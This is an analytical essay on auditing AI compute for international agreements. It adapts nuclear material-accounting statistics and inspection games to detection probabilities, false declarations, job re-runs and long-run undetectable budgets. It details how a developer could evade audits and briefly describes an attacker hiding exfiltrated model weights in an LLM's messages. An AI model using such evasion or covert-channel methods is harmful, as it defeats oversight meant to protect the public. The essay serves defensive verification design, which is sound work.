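*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) models an inspector who applies a threshold test to nuclear material and chooses the false-alarm probability. In equilibrium, the test's detection probability is just high enough to satisfy the deterrence condition, which takes into account an honest operator's losses from false alarms. The inspector has no reason to be stricter, because that would only add false alarms.

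They also calculated a harder version with two accounting periods, in which early detection matters and the operator can abandon a diversion halfway. For one set of assumed payoffs, raising the penalty from 1 to 6 times the operator's gain had these effects:

| | Penalty equal to the gain | Penalty 6 times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability | 22% | 1.7% |
| Probability of missing a diversion | 39% | 84% |
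| Probability that the operator diverts | 73% | 41% |
| Probability of an undetected diversion | 28% | 35% |

The heavier penalty deters more diversions, but the inspector responds by relaxing the test, so the chance of an undetected diversion goes up.

An inspector can avoid this outcome by announcing the inspection rule in advance and sticking to it. Suppose the auditor in the small game publicly commits to a random audit 26 percent of the time. The developer then expects to lose by diverting, and complies. The auditor's average payoff improves from −1.43 to −0.26, while the developer gets zero either way. Avenhaus and Zamir reach the same conclusion for material accounting. If the inspector commits to the equilibrium rule, the operator behaves legally in the only equilibrium, and a slightly tougher rule makes legal behavior strictly better for the operator.

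The auditor's commitment to keep auditing has to be credible, because once everyone complies, the auditor will be tempted to skip audits that seem pointless. The parties to a compute agreement could write the tolerance and the audit rate into it and choose the audits with a random draw that both sides can check. The auditor should publish the rule but keep secret which jobs the next draw will select.

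Deterrence can justify a loose tolerance. If a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a diversion of 3×10^25 FLOP at the example facility, the auditor could set the tolerance at 3.6×10^25. With normally distributed errors, an honest developer would then set off the alarm about once in 30,000 quarters. But a developer could divert 2×10^25 FLOP with a 4 percent chance of detection. Avenhaus and Zamir's model rules out this strategy by assuming that anything below a critical amount is worthless to the operator. That simplification is reasonable for a bomb, but the value of extra training compute probably rises more gradually. So a compute auditor would have to check the deterrence condition for smaller diversions as well as for the goal quantity.

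The main weakness of all these games is that they need payoffs. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the game theorist Akira Okada distinguishes technical parameters, such as detection probabilities, from "political parameters", which describe what each side wants. Technical parameters are enough to plan for catching a violation quickly, but deterrence also requires political ones. Recent work on AI has the same difficulty. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor checking whether an AI operator has removed the influence of certain data from a model, and it assumes that the auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the model and the share of data to remove. For compute, these games have one advantage over the expected-cost method, because the regime can set the penalty itself even if it has to guess the gain from a violation.

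### What higher detection costs

A higher detection probability also requires more inspection effort. Mullen and Reardon (1981), in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, used a computer model to estimate the effort needed to inspect plants that make nuclear fuel from low-enriched uranium. Across 62 hypothetical cases, inspections took between 130 and 500 inspector-days a year. Lowering the detection goal from 99 to 90 percent reduced the effort by 15 to 20 percent, mostly because inspectors had to test fewer items. Changing the false-alarm probability between 1 and 10 percent made very little difference. Raising the goal quantity from 25 to 125 kg of uranium-235 had a larger effect, cutting the average effort from 359 to 223 inspector-days.

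However, the inspectors in the model seldom achieved their target detection probability. At many of the plants, no amount of sampling could overcome the systematic measurement error, and in some cases inspectors could not meet even a 20 percent goal. A stricter goal then cost more without detecting more violations. The quality of the inspectors' instruments had the largest effect on the detection probability they achieved.

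The extra work needed for a higher detection probability is easier to see when an auditor checks a random sample of individual records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who hides stolen data in a language model's messages. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a verifier needs 460 samples for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, and 230 for a 90 percent chance. Each tenfold cut in the chance of a miss requires another 230 samples. But if the verifier must find 100 such messages to be sure of an attack, a 99 percent chance of finding them requires 12,460 samples. The standard of proof can therefore affect the number of samples far more than the detection probability does.

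In a threshold test on total compute, a higher detection probability requires a smaller σ if the false alarm rate and goal quantity stay the same. With 5 percent false alarms, raising detection from 90 to 99 percent requires cutting σ by about a quarter. If all the error were random and came from sampling, the auditor would need about 84 percent more samples.

### AI proposals that name a number

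Proposals for verifying AI agreements rarely state a required detection probability. The 99 percent in the work on stolen model weights is only an example of a confidence level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closest to deriving a requirement. It models two countries that agree to restrain their AI development, either of which might secretly press ahead. Verification produces findings at an average rate of m per month, and each country has a window of w months in which the other must catch it. The detection probability is:

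D = 1 − e^(−m × w)

With the paper's assumed payoffs, a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter a secret advance. This matches the simple inequality with a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5. For the country that is behind, the window is initially 12 months, so verification has to produce an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

At that rate, a country that tried to break out would still succeed 68 percent of the time. If the model's payoffs are right, no country would try. But a government that misjudged its rival, or faced a leader willing to gamble, would have little protection. The paper therefore treats the largest acceptable chance of a successful breakout as a separate requirement. I think compute audits should do the same. A regime can rely on deterrence for violations it could survive, but should demand a high detection probability for the rest.

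Both countries have to consent to the verification, which limits the detection probability they can achieve. In the model, the burden of verification outweighs a country's gain from cooperation above about 0.056 findings a month, which corresponds to a detection probability of 49 percent over a 12-month window. Reaching 90 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries would accept. If the window were shorter than about seven months and the other values stayed the same, even the rate needed for deterrence would be higher than they would accept.

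## When the declaration itself may be false

The balance test compares measured compute with declared compute, so a developer can defeat it by declaring too much. Suppose the example facility's developer diverts 3×10^25 FLOP in a quarter and adds 3×10^25 FLOP of invented customer requests to its declaration. Unexplained compute then consists only of honest error, and the alarm goes off 5 percent of the time, as often as it would for an honest developer. Better meters would not help, and a lower tolerance would increase alarms equally for this developer and honest ones.

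Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden compute a power meter can rule out, but they have to assume that the declared work really ran, and they treat checking this as a separate problem. Unless someone solves that problem, the tolerance limits only the diversions that a developer doesn't cover up with a false declaration.

### The second nuclear test

Nuclear operators have the same opportunity. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) describes two strategies for an operator who wants to steal material. The operator can leave the records alone and hope that inspectors attribute the material unaccounted for (MUF) to measurement error. The operator can also falsify the records so that the loss doesn't show up in MUF, and hope that inspectors either don't check the false entries or blame the discrepancy on their instruments.

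To catch falsified records, inspectors measure a random sample of items themselves. For each class of items, they take the average difference between the operator's figures and their own and multiply it by the number of items in the class. They then add the results for all classes to get the statistic D, counting shipments and ending stock as negative, as in MUF.

A statistical manual by the IAEA (1982) shows how a theft affects the two figures. A plant starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so 700 should remain, but someone has taken 100. The example ignores measurement error and assumes that the inspectors check everything.

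| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true ending stock, 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false ending stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments 20 too high and ending stock 30 too high | 50 | −50 | 100 |

MUF reveals a theft that the operator has not covered up, and D reveals the cover-up. MUF − D gives the whole loss in every case, because subtracting D replaces the operator's figures with the inspectors'. None of these three statistics covers material that the inspectors never see, just as checks at a known data center do not cover a hidden one.

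For compute, let *verified compute* be the auditor's own estimate of how much computation the declared jobs took, and let the *overstatement* be declared compute minus verified compute. Then:

unexplained compute + overstatement = measured compute − verified compute

In the opening example, unexplained compute is zero on average, but the overstatement is 3×10^25 FLOP, so the sum reveals the full diversion.

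An auditor could test the two parts separately or test only their sum. Two separate tests have to split the allowed false-alarm probability. If their errors are independent and the total allowed is 5 percent, each test can have a false-alarm probability of about 2.5 percent, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96.

A single test on MUF − D often does better than separate tests on MUF and D, partly because many of the operator's errors affect both quantities and cancel in the difference. At one uranium fuel plant in the IAEA manual, σ is 212 kg for MUF, 293 kg for D and 202 kg for MUF − D. If someone steals 1,500 kg there in the way that is hardest to detect, a test on MUF − D combined with spot checks of single items misses the theft 7 percent of the time. With separate tests, the highest miss probability found in the manual was about 10 percent. Giving D a larger share of the false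 alarms, 3.5 percent against 2.1 percent for MUF, made little difference.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic still favor separate tests, because inspectors can tell where the problem might be from which test raises the alarm. A compute auditor could get most of both advantages by using the sum to decide whether to raise an alarm and looking at the two parts only afterwards.

### How many declared jobs to check

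To estimate verified compute, the auditor has to re-run or inspect a sample of the declared jobs. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this between rival states. Devices on the data center's network cables continuously send the auditor hashes of the traffic, short codes that commit the developer to the data without revealing it. The auditor later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility on its own site, where computers that each side trusts repeat the work. The developer cannot fabricate evidence for the chosen jobs after the draw because it has already committed to its records.

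If a fraction f of the jobs is false, n random checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The number of checks needed is therefore:

n = ln(allowed miss probability) / ln(1 − f)

If 5 percent of equal-sized jobs are false and the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of missing them all, the result is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 checks. This is enough even if the developer declares a million jobs, and with 200 jobs the number falls only to 51. The share of false jobs matters far more. The auditor needs 29 checks if 10 percent are false and 299 if 1 percent are.

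#### Jobs of different sizes

Real jobs range from a single query to a training run lasting months. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 jobs, and the only false one is an invented training run that makes up 5 percent of the declared compute. An auditor who picks 59 jobs at random has about a 6 percent chance of finding it.

The solution is to sample jobs in proportion to their compute. The auditor picks a random FLOP from the declared total and checks the job it belongs to. Each draw has a 5 percent chance of selecting the invented run, so 59 draws have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. The same number of draws is enough however the developer divides the false compute among jobs. For a very large run, the auditor could check only a short segment around the chosen FLOP.

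The IAEA manual allocates checks in nearly the same way. In its example, 12,000 items of 20 kg get 470 checks and 47,760 items of 5 kg get 475, because the two classes contain almost the same amount of uranium. A class of 2,770 items with less than half a kilogram each gets 3 checks. For three different ways of spreading a 1,500 kg theft over the plant's seven classes, the manual gives a chance of between 4 and 5 percent of missing the theft.

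#### Small overstatements

A developer could also inflate every real job slightly instead of inventing a few. Every job the auditor checks would then be overstated, but the auditor would have to distinguish the overstatement from measurement error. Suppose each re-run measures a job's compute with a random error of 10 percent, and all the re-runs share a systematic error of 1.5 percent. Over 59 equal-sized jobs, the random error averages down to 1.3 percent. Combined with the systematic error, this makes σ for the overstatement about 2 percent of declared compute. With a multiplier of 1.96, the auditor would almost certainly detect a 10 percent inflation, but would detect a 5 percent inflation only 71 percent of the time. Checking ten times as many jobs would raise that only to about 90 percent, because the systematic error would remain.

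The normal distribution is a poor approximation when the false entries are few and large. If 5 percent of the declared compute is invented and the auditor makes only 12 draws, the estimated overstatement (apart from measurement error) is zero 54 percent of the time and at least 8 percent otherwise. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the same problem in nuclear inspections. Falsified data widen the spread of D and MUF − D, so detection probabilities based on the σ for honest data can be far too high. For invented jobs, the auditor should use the sampling formula instead.

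#### What re-runs add to a power meter

Re-runs can also improve the balance test. A developer can hide work from a power meter without inventing any jobs, by making the declared work use less energy than the auditor expects. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that a meter on one A100 chip could fail to rule out. If the auditor knows only the declared number format, the limit is 1.16 times what the chip could do in that format over the whole period, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. In a practical test, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

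If the auditor re-runs the declared work and measures its energy use, the limit falls to 0.34. This assumes that the auditor's chips closely match the developer's. That seems reasonable for chips of the same model, since Kimpson and colleagues found that four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. But the auditor also has to know the clock speed of the developer's chips, which affects the energy per operation. Otherwise the limit stays around 1. No method of monitoring clock speed is ready for use.

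Even 0.34 is more than ten times the example facility's σ of 3 percent. That σ describes honest error, but a developer who manipulates energy use could create much more uncertainty.

### When honest re-runs do not match

A re-run can give a different result even if the developer was honest. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which can occasionally change a word in a language model's output. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that many inference systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together are the same. They would require the developer to log these details along with the random seeds. An incomplete log or a hardware fault could still cause a mismatch, and they recommend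 testing the system beforehand to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them.

Job checks therefore need their own tolerance. Suppose that 1 percent of honest re-runs fail to match. If the auditor makes 59 checks a quarter and raises an alarm at the first mismatch, an honest developer will set off the alarm in 45 percent of quarters. If the auditor instead waits for four mismatches, it would need 128 checks to keep a 95 percent chance of catching a developer when 5 percent of its jobs are false, and the false-alarm probability would fall to 4 percent.

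Repeating each re-run that fails takes fewer resources. If innocent mismatches are random, only one honest job in 10,000 will fail twice, and the false-alarm probability over 59 checks falls to 0.6 percent. An invented job should fail every time. But repeating the run won't help if an honest job fails for a permanent reason, such as a software version missing from the log.

### Checking work while it runs

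A successful re-run shows that a declared job is genuine, but the chips may also have done other work. Kimpson's November 2026 experiment addresses this gap by measuring a chip's supply current. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded the current 62 times, covering idle time, permitted inference, training and calculations unrelated to AI, and described each five-second window by 25 features of how the current fluctuated.

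The detector learned from permitted work, which consisted of idle time, prompt reading and text generation. When run as a continuous monitor, it examined a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five windows exceeded its threshold.

The detection rate of at least 99.9 percent for disguised training comes from recordings that Kimpson made during development. The monitor's results are stronger evidence because they come from a separate test day. The 188 hidden episodes it caught lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The evidence on false alarms is weaker because the 8.8 hours of permitted work that day included less than half an hour of text generation. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, but the true rate for such work could still be as high as six an hour.

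Kimpson compared this approach with classifiers that learn from examples of training. A classifier fitted to the same set of recordings did nearly as well. One fitted to a different set of recordings from the same chip caught only 0.6 percent of the windows in the best-hidden training run and flagged all prompt reading as training.

An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip's work looks different from the declared work. When the chip ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. The developer therefore has to declare every type of work, and the auditor has to record examples of each on more than one day. In one check, a detector based on four minutes of text generation flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

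Mistakes in these recordings can make the monitor useless without anyone noticing. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the data the detector learned from but included it when setting the threshold. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem. An auditor can check for this by running known training on the chip. The working detector flagged every window of ordinary training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent. The known training has to be as hard to detect as a real violation, because a partly weakened detector may still flag the easy cases.

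Kimpson did not test one probe on several chips, and a commercial data center runs many more kinds of work than the three in the experiment. The method is promising as an additional check, but its detection rates do not yet apply to a whole facility.

### Combining the balance test with job checks

Suppose the auditor of the example facility can do only 12 job checks a quarter, with jobs sampled in proportion to their compute. The auditor splits a 5 percent false-alarm allowance equally between the balance test and the job checks. The balance test's 2.5 percent puts its tolerance at 1.8×10^25 FLOP. In the job checks, the auditor repeats any re-run that fails.

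The developer diverts 3×10^25 FLOP. It leaves half of this undeclared and covers the other half with invented jobs. Average unexplained compute is then 1.5×10^25 FLOP, and the balance test detects it with probability Φ(1.67 − 1.96), or 38 percent. The developer has declared 2.85×10^26 FLOP, of which 5.3 percent is invented. Twelve checks find at least one invented job with probability 1 − 0.947^12, or 48 percent. Each test would probably miss the violation, but if they are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

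0.62 × 0.52 = 0.32

So at least one of them catches it 68 percent of the time. The next table shows other ways of dividing the same diversion, ignoring false alarms from the job checks.

| Left undeclared (FLOP) | Covered by invented jobs (FLOP) | Balance test | 12 job checks | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 | 0 | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| 1.5×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 | 38% | 48% | 68% |
| 1×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 20% | 58% | 66% |
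| 0 | 3×10^25 | 2.5% | 72% | 72% |

The developer is least likely to be caught when it covers about two thirds of the diversion, which leaves the auditor a 66 percent chance of detection. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic call this minimum the guaranteed probability of detection, and it is the right figure to compare with a regime's goal.

With 59 job checks, the guaranteed probability rises to about 92 percent. The developer's best strategy is then to invent nothing and rely on the error in the meters, so further job checks would not help. The IAEA manual has a more extreme example, a plutonium fuel plant where σ for MUF − D is 4.6 kg and the goal quantity is 8 kg. An operator who takes the plutonium and leaves the records alone escapes detection 59 percent of the time, however many items the inspectors spot-check.

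#### If the tests are not independent

Multiplying the two miss probabilities is correct only if the tests' misses are independent. That assumption is reasonable in the example, because power meter error does not affect which jobs a random draw selects. In the worst case, the tests would miss the same violations, and together they would catch the evenly split diversion only 48 percent of the time, no more than the job checks alone.

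If the auditor relied on the same log, kept by the developer, to count the active chips and to list the jobs, the developer could hide the work of some chips from both tests by leaving those chips out of the log. The auditor should therefore count the chips independently.

In nuclear inspections, MUF and D are not independent, because both use the operator's measurements. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that ignoring this made almost no difference at a reprocessing plant, but the IAEA manual warns that it can lead to completely wrong conclusions. Suppose an operator steals 1,500 kg of uranium, hides half of the loss by slightly falsifying many entries, and does not hide the rest. Treating the tests as independent gives about a 2.7 percent chance that both miss the theft, while the manual's calculation gives 1 percent. The dependence helps the inspectors in this case, because operator measurement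 errors that happen to make MUF look smaller also widen the gap between the operator's figures and the inspectors'.

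## How undetected compute adds up over many audits

The calculations so far have covered one quarter, but a regime would audit the same facility for years. The *undetectable budget* is the most compute a developer can divert while its chance of being caught stays below the level the regime demands, here 95 percent. At the example facility, repeated audits cut this budget by about a third as a share of all compute, because errors average out as data accumulates, but the number of FLOP in it keeps growing.

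### Adding the quarters together

Suppose four consecutive quarterly audits find 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.1×10^25 FLOP of unexplained compute. Each figure is below the tolerance of 1.5×10^25 FLOP, so an auditor who considers each quarter separately never raises an alarm. An auditor who keeps the figures can also test their total, 4.6×10^25 FLOP. Whether that total is suspicious depends on σ for the whole year.

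The honest error in each quarter is a random part R, which changes from quarter to quarter, plus a systematic part S, which doesn't. Over N quarters:

total error = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) + N × S

The variances of the random parts add, so their combined standard deviation grows with √N. The systematic part is the same number added N times, so its standard deviation grows with N:

σ(total) = √(N × σ_R² + N² × σ_S²)

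At the example facility, σ_R is 7.2×10^24 FLOP and σ_S is 5.4×10^24 FLOP. Over four quarters, σ for the total is 2.6×10^25 FLOP, and the tolerance is 4.3×10^25 FLOP for a false-alarm probability of 5 percent. The total of 4.6×10^25 FLOP therefore sets off an alarm, although no single quarter did.

Dividing by the compute the facility performs in N quarters turns σ into a percentage:

σ(total), as a share of all compute = √(2.4²/N + 1.8²) percent

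Each additional audit shrinks the random term but not the systematic term. With a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 95 percent detection rate, the undetectable budget is 3.29 times this σ.

| Quarters added together | Random error | Systematic error | Undetectable budget, as a share of all compute | Undetectable budget (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 3.0×10^25 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 8.5×10^25 |
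| 12 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 2.3×10^26 |
| 40 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 6.1% | 7.3×10^26 |
| No limit | 0% | 1.8% | 5.9% | No limit |

Most of the improvement comes in the first year. After that, the share falls slowly toward a minimum of 5.9 percent, which is 3.29 times the systematic error. After ten years of audits, the developer could still use about 1.8×10^25 FLOP per quarter undetected.

The amount would grow even without systematic error. If the whole 3 percent error were random, the budget over twelve quarters would be 2.8 percent of all compute. That is less than half the figure in the table, but it is still 1.0×10^26 FLOP, more than three times the budget for one quarter.

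A few errors cancel completely rather than just averaging out. If the developer books the last week of a training run in the following quarter, one quarter's unexplained compute is too high and the next is too low by the same amount, so the total is unaffected. Nuclear inspectors benefit more from this because the stock at the end of one period is also the stock at the start of the next, so a mistake in measuring it appears in both balances with opposite signs.

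#### How long a period to add up

A budget that grows without limit matters only if a developer can use compute that it collects slowly. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe how a cloud customer could do this by splitting a large training run into consecutive jobs, each too small to report, and starting each job from the partly trained model that the previous one produced. They assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. They regard the reporting rule as effective if hiding the work stretches it to three years or more, because the state of the art will have moved on by then.

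Over 18 months at the example facility, the undetectable budget is 6.7 percent of all compute, or 1.2×10^26 FLOP. That is more than the threshold in the withdrawn US export rule, and the developer could use that much by running the secret work on about a fifteenth of its chips the whole time. A goal quantity of 3×10^25 FLOP per quarter is therefore a poor guide to what a patient developer could build. The regime also needs a goal for a longer period, and 18 months seems a sensible minimum.

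Such a goal can be very hard to meet. To have a 95 percent chance of catching 3×10^25 FLOP spread over a year, the auditor would need to get σ down to 0.76 percent of the year's compute, and the systematic error alone is more than twice that.

#### False alarms that keep coming back

How σ divides into random and systematic error matters much more over many audits than in a single one. Suppose the auditor correctly puts σ at 3 percent for one quarter but assumes it is all random. The auditor would then expect a σ of 1.5 percent for the year's total compute, when the true figure is 2.2 percent. A tolerance meant to give a false alarm rate of 5 percent would instead give 13 percent after one year and 23 percent after three.

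Even with the right σ, false alarms will tend to fall on the same developers every year. Once the random errors have mostly averaged out, the result of the test on the total depends almost entirely on whether a developer's systematic error exceeds the tolerance. With a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, it does for about one honest developer in twenty. That developer will fail year after year and stay wrongly under suspicion more or less permanently, while most others will never fail.

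### Recalibrating lowers the floor

In the error model that Shoman describes for nuclear accounting, an instrument's systematic error stays the same until the next calibration, then takes a new value. If each new value is independent of the last, the errors from different calibrations average out like random errors. The auditor can therefore lower the floor by recalibrating, even if each calibration is no more accurate than the one before.

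*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) gives figures for a hypothetical reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. It divides 300 working days into 60 periods. σ is 4 kg for one period. Over all 60, it is 154 kg if the instruments are never recalibrated, but 21 kg if they are recalibrated after every period. Multiplying σ by the usual factor of 3.29 gives the smallest loss that inspectors would reliably catch, which recalibration reduces from about 510 kg to 70 kg.

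At the example facility, the result depends on whether the auditor redoes the energy conversion (1.5 percent error), the meter calibration (1 percent error) or both.

| What the auditor renews | Undetectable budget over 12 quarters | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| The meters' calibration, every quarter | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| The energy conversion, every quarter | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Both, once a year | 4.1% | None |
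| Both, every quarter | 2.8% | None |

Re-estimating the conversion factor helps more than recalibrating the meters, because the conversion factor's error is larger. Over three years, doing both once a year helps slightly more than re-estimating the conversion factor every quarter without recalibrating the meters.

More audits of the same kind achieve almost nothing by comparison. Another three years of audits without recalibration would lower the budget only from 6.3 to 6.1 percent. Dividing each year into 26 audits instead of four would not help either, because the year's total would contain the same errors.

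In practice there will usually be some floor, because new calibrations are rarely independent of old ones. If a laboratory checks the meters against the same reference instrument every year, any error in that instrument carries over into each calibration. An auditor can lower the floor by also changing the measurement method, for example by estimating compute from power in some quarters and from chip-hours and timed re-runs in others. If the two methods had independent systematic errors of 1.8 percent each, alternating between them would lower the floor from 5.9 to 4.2 percent. However, this wouldn't remove errors in declared compute. If the declaration leaves out some of the operations in every training run, the gap will remain whichever method the auditor uses.

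Recalibration also helps the auditor tell a faulty meter from a small permanent diversion. If a steady gap remains after several independent calibrations, meter error is a much less likely cause.

### Sudden and gradual diversions

A developer can hide the same amount of compute much more easily by diverting it slowly. If the developer diverts 3×10^25 FLOP at the example facility within one quarter, the audit of that quarter catches it 95 percent of the time. If the developer spreads the diversion over a year, a test on the year's total catches it 31 percent of the time. Over three years, the probability falls to 11 percent, not much above the false-alarm rate.

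A constant diversion is the hardest to detect. A developer that diverts the same amount of compute every quarter, starting before the first audit, produces the same figures as an honest developer with a slightly larger systematic error. A diversion that starts or stops after the first audit is easier to detect, because the auditor can compare quarters, and the systematic error cancels in the comparison.

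Suppose a developer is honest for twelve quarters and then diverts 1.5×10^25 FLOP in each of the next four. A test on the total for those four quarters catches this 75 percent of the time. A test that compares their average with that of the previous twelve catches it 98 percent of the time, if the calibration and the mix of work have stayed the same.

In simulations by Avenhaus and colleagues, if the operator of a reference plant takes 50 kg of plutonium evenly over all 60 periods and nobody recalibrates, the best possible test detects the loss 9 percent of the time. If the operator takes the same 50 kg in two bursts of six periods each, tests that compare each balance with earlier ones detect it at least about 98 percent of the time. But these tests detected a constant loss of 500 kg only 22 to 50 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for a test on the total. These tests also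 require the inspector to know exactly how the errors in different periods are related.

Recalibrating the meters makes quarters harder to compare, because the resulting shift in the figures can look like the start of a diversion or hide one. An auditor could measure this shift by running the old and new meters side by side for a while. Starting the audits while the developer still has little reason to cheat would also help, because the early quarters could then serve as a baseline.

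### Why the test on the total is hardest to evade

An auditor who sees the facility every quarter can test each quarter separately or test the year as a whole. A fair comparison gives both methods the same chance of raising any false alarm during the year. For simplicity, this example assumes that the 3 percent error is purely random. Four separate tests then need a multiplier of 2.23 instead of 1.645 to keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5 percent. The table shows how often each method catches a total diversion of 4×10^25 FLOP.

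| How the developer spreads 4×10^25 FLOP | Separate quarterly tests | One test on the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| All in one quarter | 99% | 72% |
| Evenly over two quarters | 75% | 72% |
| Evenly over three quarters | 54% | 72% |
| 10^25 in each of four quarters | 43% | 72% |

Separate tests work better than a test on the total if the developer is in a hurry. But a developer who knows about the separate tests can spread the diversion evenly across audits and be caught only 43 percent of the time. Spreading it doesn't help against a test on the total, because the total is the same however the developer divides the diversion.

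No other way of combining the four figures guarantees more than 72 percent. Avenhaus and Jaech showed this for nuclear material in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), and Avenhaus and colleagues set out the reasoning.

If the auditor knew how the developer had spread the diversion, the best test, by the Neyman–Pearson result, would be a weighted sum of the quarterly figures, with more weight on quarters in which the developer took more and less on quarters with larger errors. If the developer took the same amount every quarter and the errors are the same size, the weights are equal and the best test is the total. So no test with 5 percent false alarms can catch an even spread more than 72 percent of the time, and every such test has a worst case of 72 percent or less. The test on the total achieves 72 percent against every spread, so no test offers a better guarantee.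 The even spread is also the developer's best plan, since any other would give some test a better chance of catching the diversion.

If the quarters have different errors, the developer's best plan is to take more when measurement is poor:

amount taken in a quarter = M × covariance of that quarter's error with the total error ÷ variance of the total error

For example, if σ is 6 percent in one quarter and 3 percent in the other three, and the errors are independent, the developer should make 57 percent of the diversion in the poorly measured quarter. The auditor's best response is still to test the total. The same formula covers systematic errors that persist from quarter to quarter. In the facility's original error model, where every quarter has the same random and systematic error, the formula again spreads the diversion evenly across the quarters.

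According to Sandia Labs, monthly balances would not raise the highest detection probability that a regulator can guarantee for a loss over three months.

#### What the proof assumes

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which suit compute better than others. The auditor has to fix the period in advance and wait until it ends to decide. The errors have to be normally distributed, with variances and covariances the auditor knows. The developer's records have to be genuine, so the auditor still needs job checks to catch invented work. The result also assumes that only the total diversion matters, not when it happens.

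Timing is the most doubtful of these for compute, since a developer could finish and copy a secret model long before a yearly test. Avenhaus and Zamir examined what happens when delay harms the inspector. In their basic game, where delay is harmless, the inspector's best strategy is the test on the total. In their two-period version, the inspector can raise an alarm after either period and loses more if the operator takes material early. They measured the loss from delay on a scale where a full undetected diversion counts as a loss of 1 for the inspector, and set the operator's penalty at twice its gain. The table shows some of their results.

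| Cost of delay | Alarm level in the first period, as a multiple of the critical amount | Share of the diversion that the operator takes in the first period | Probability of missing a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 50% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 32% | 60% |

As delay becomes more costly, the inspector intervenes earlier and the operator postpones more of the diversion. The chance of missing it hardly changes.

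### What frequent audits still buy

Frequent audits give earlier warning of large diversions. *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences* (Avenhaus, 1984) separates the two aims of nuclear safeguards, a high probability of detection and a short expected time until detection. Waiting for the total across all audits makes detection more likely but delays it.

If the auditor of the example facility tests every two weeks and keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year at about 5 percent, each test needs a multiplier of 2.88. The audit then has a 95 percent chance of catching a diversion of 1.3×10^25 FLOP within a single two-week period, as soon as that period ends. That is more than a quarter of what the facility can do in two weeks, so a diversion this large would be sudden and fairly brazen. A yearly test would usually miss it, and any alarm could come almost a year late.

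An auditor can get much of this benefit without giving up the yearly test. In the example with purely random errors, suppose the auditor allows a 1 percent chance of a false alarm across the four quarterly tests and 4 percent for the test on the year's total. The yearly test then detects 4×10^25 FLOP spread evenly over the year 68 percent of the time, instead of 72 percent. If the developer uses all of it in one quarter, that quarter's test detects it 95 percent of the time, without waiting for the end of the year.

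Avenhaus and colleagues found that allowing an earlier alarm reduced the detection probability by a similarly small amount at their reference plant. For a loss of about 20 kg over two periods, waiting for the total gave a detection probability of 95 percent. When they also allowed an alarm after the first period, with the same overall false-alarm probability, detection fell to between 93 and 94 percent.

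*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) suggests a different compromise, which is to evaluate the data every day or every ten days but decide only once a year whether to raise an alarm. A yearly decision is convenient for nuclear plants because many partly shut down and clean out their equipment annually, which makes the material easier to measure. Data centers have no such pause, and a secret training run may take only weeks, so waiting a year to decide seems a poor fit for compute. But the auditor could still look at the figures more often than it runs formal tests, and use the extra readings to choose which jobs to check.

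### Spreading a violation over several sites

The same arithmetic applies to sites. If a developer runs four facilities like the example, the combined undetectable budget for one quarter depends on whether the sites share systematic errors. If they all use the same meters and conversion factor, the budget is 7.1 percent of the combined compute, or 8.5×10^25 FLOP, the same as for four quarters at one site. If a different team calibrates each site independently, it falls to 4.9 percent, or 5.9×10^25 FLOP. Using one standard method everywhere is cheaper and easier to explain to the developer, but a single mistake then affects every site in the same direction.

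Testing the combined figure for all sites also catches a thinly spread diversion more often than testing each site separately, if the overall false-alarm rate is the same. In the earlier example of a developer that takes 7.5×10^24 FLOP from each of four sites, separate audits caught the diversion 61 percent of the time. But each audit allowed a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so an honest developer would face a false alarm at one or more sites in almost one in five quarters. If the auditor holds the overall false-alarm probability to 5 percent, separate tests catch the diversion 29 percent of the time, and a test on the combined figure catches it 51 percent of the time.

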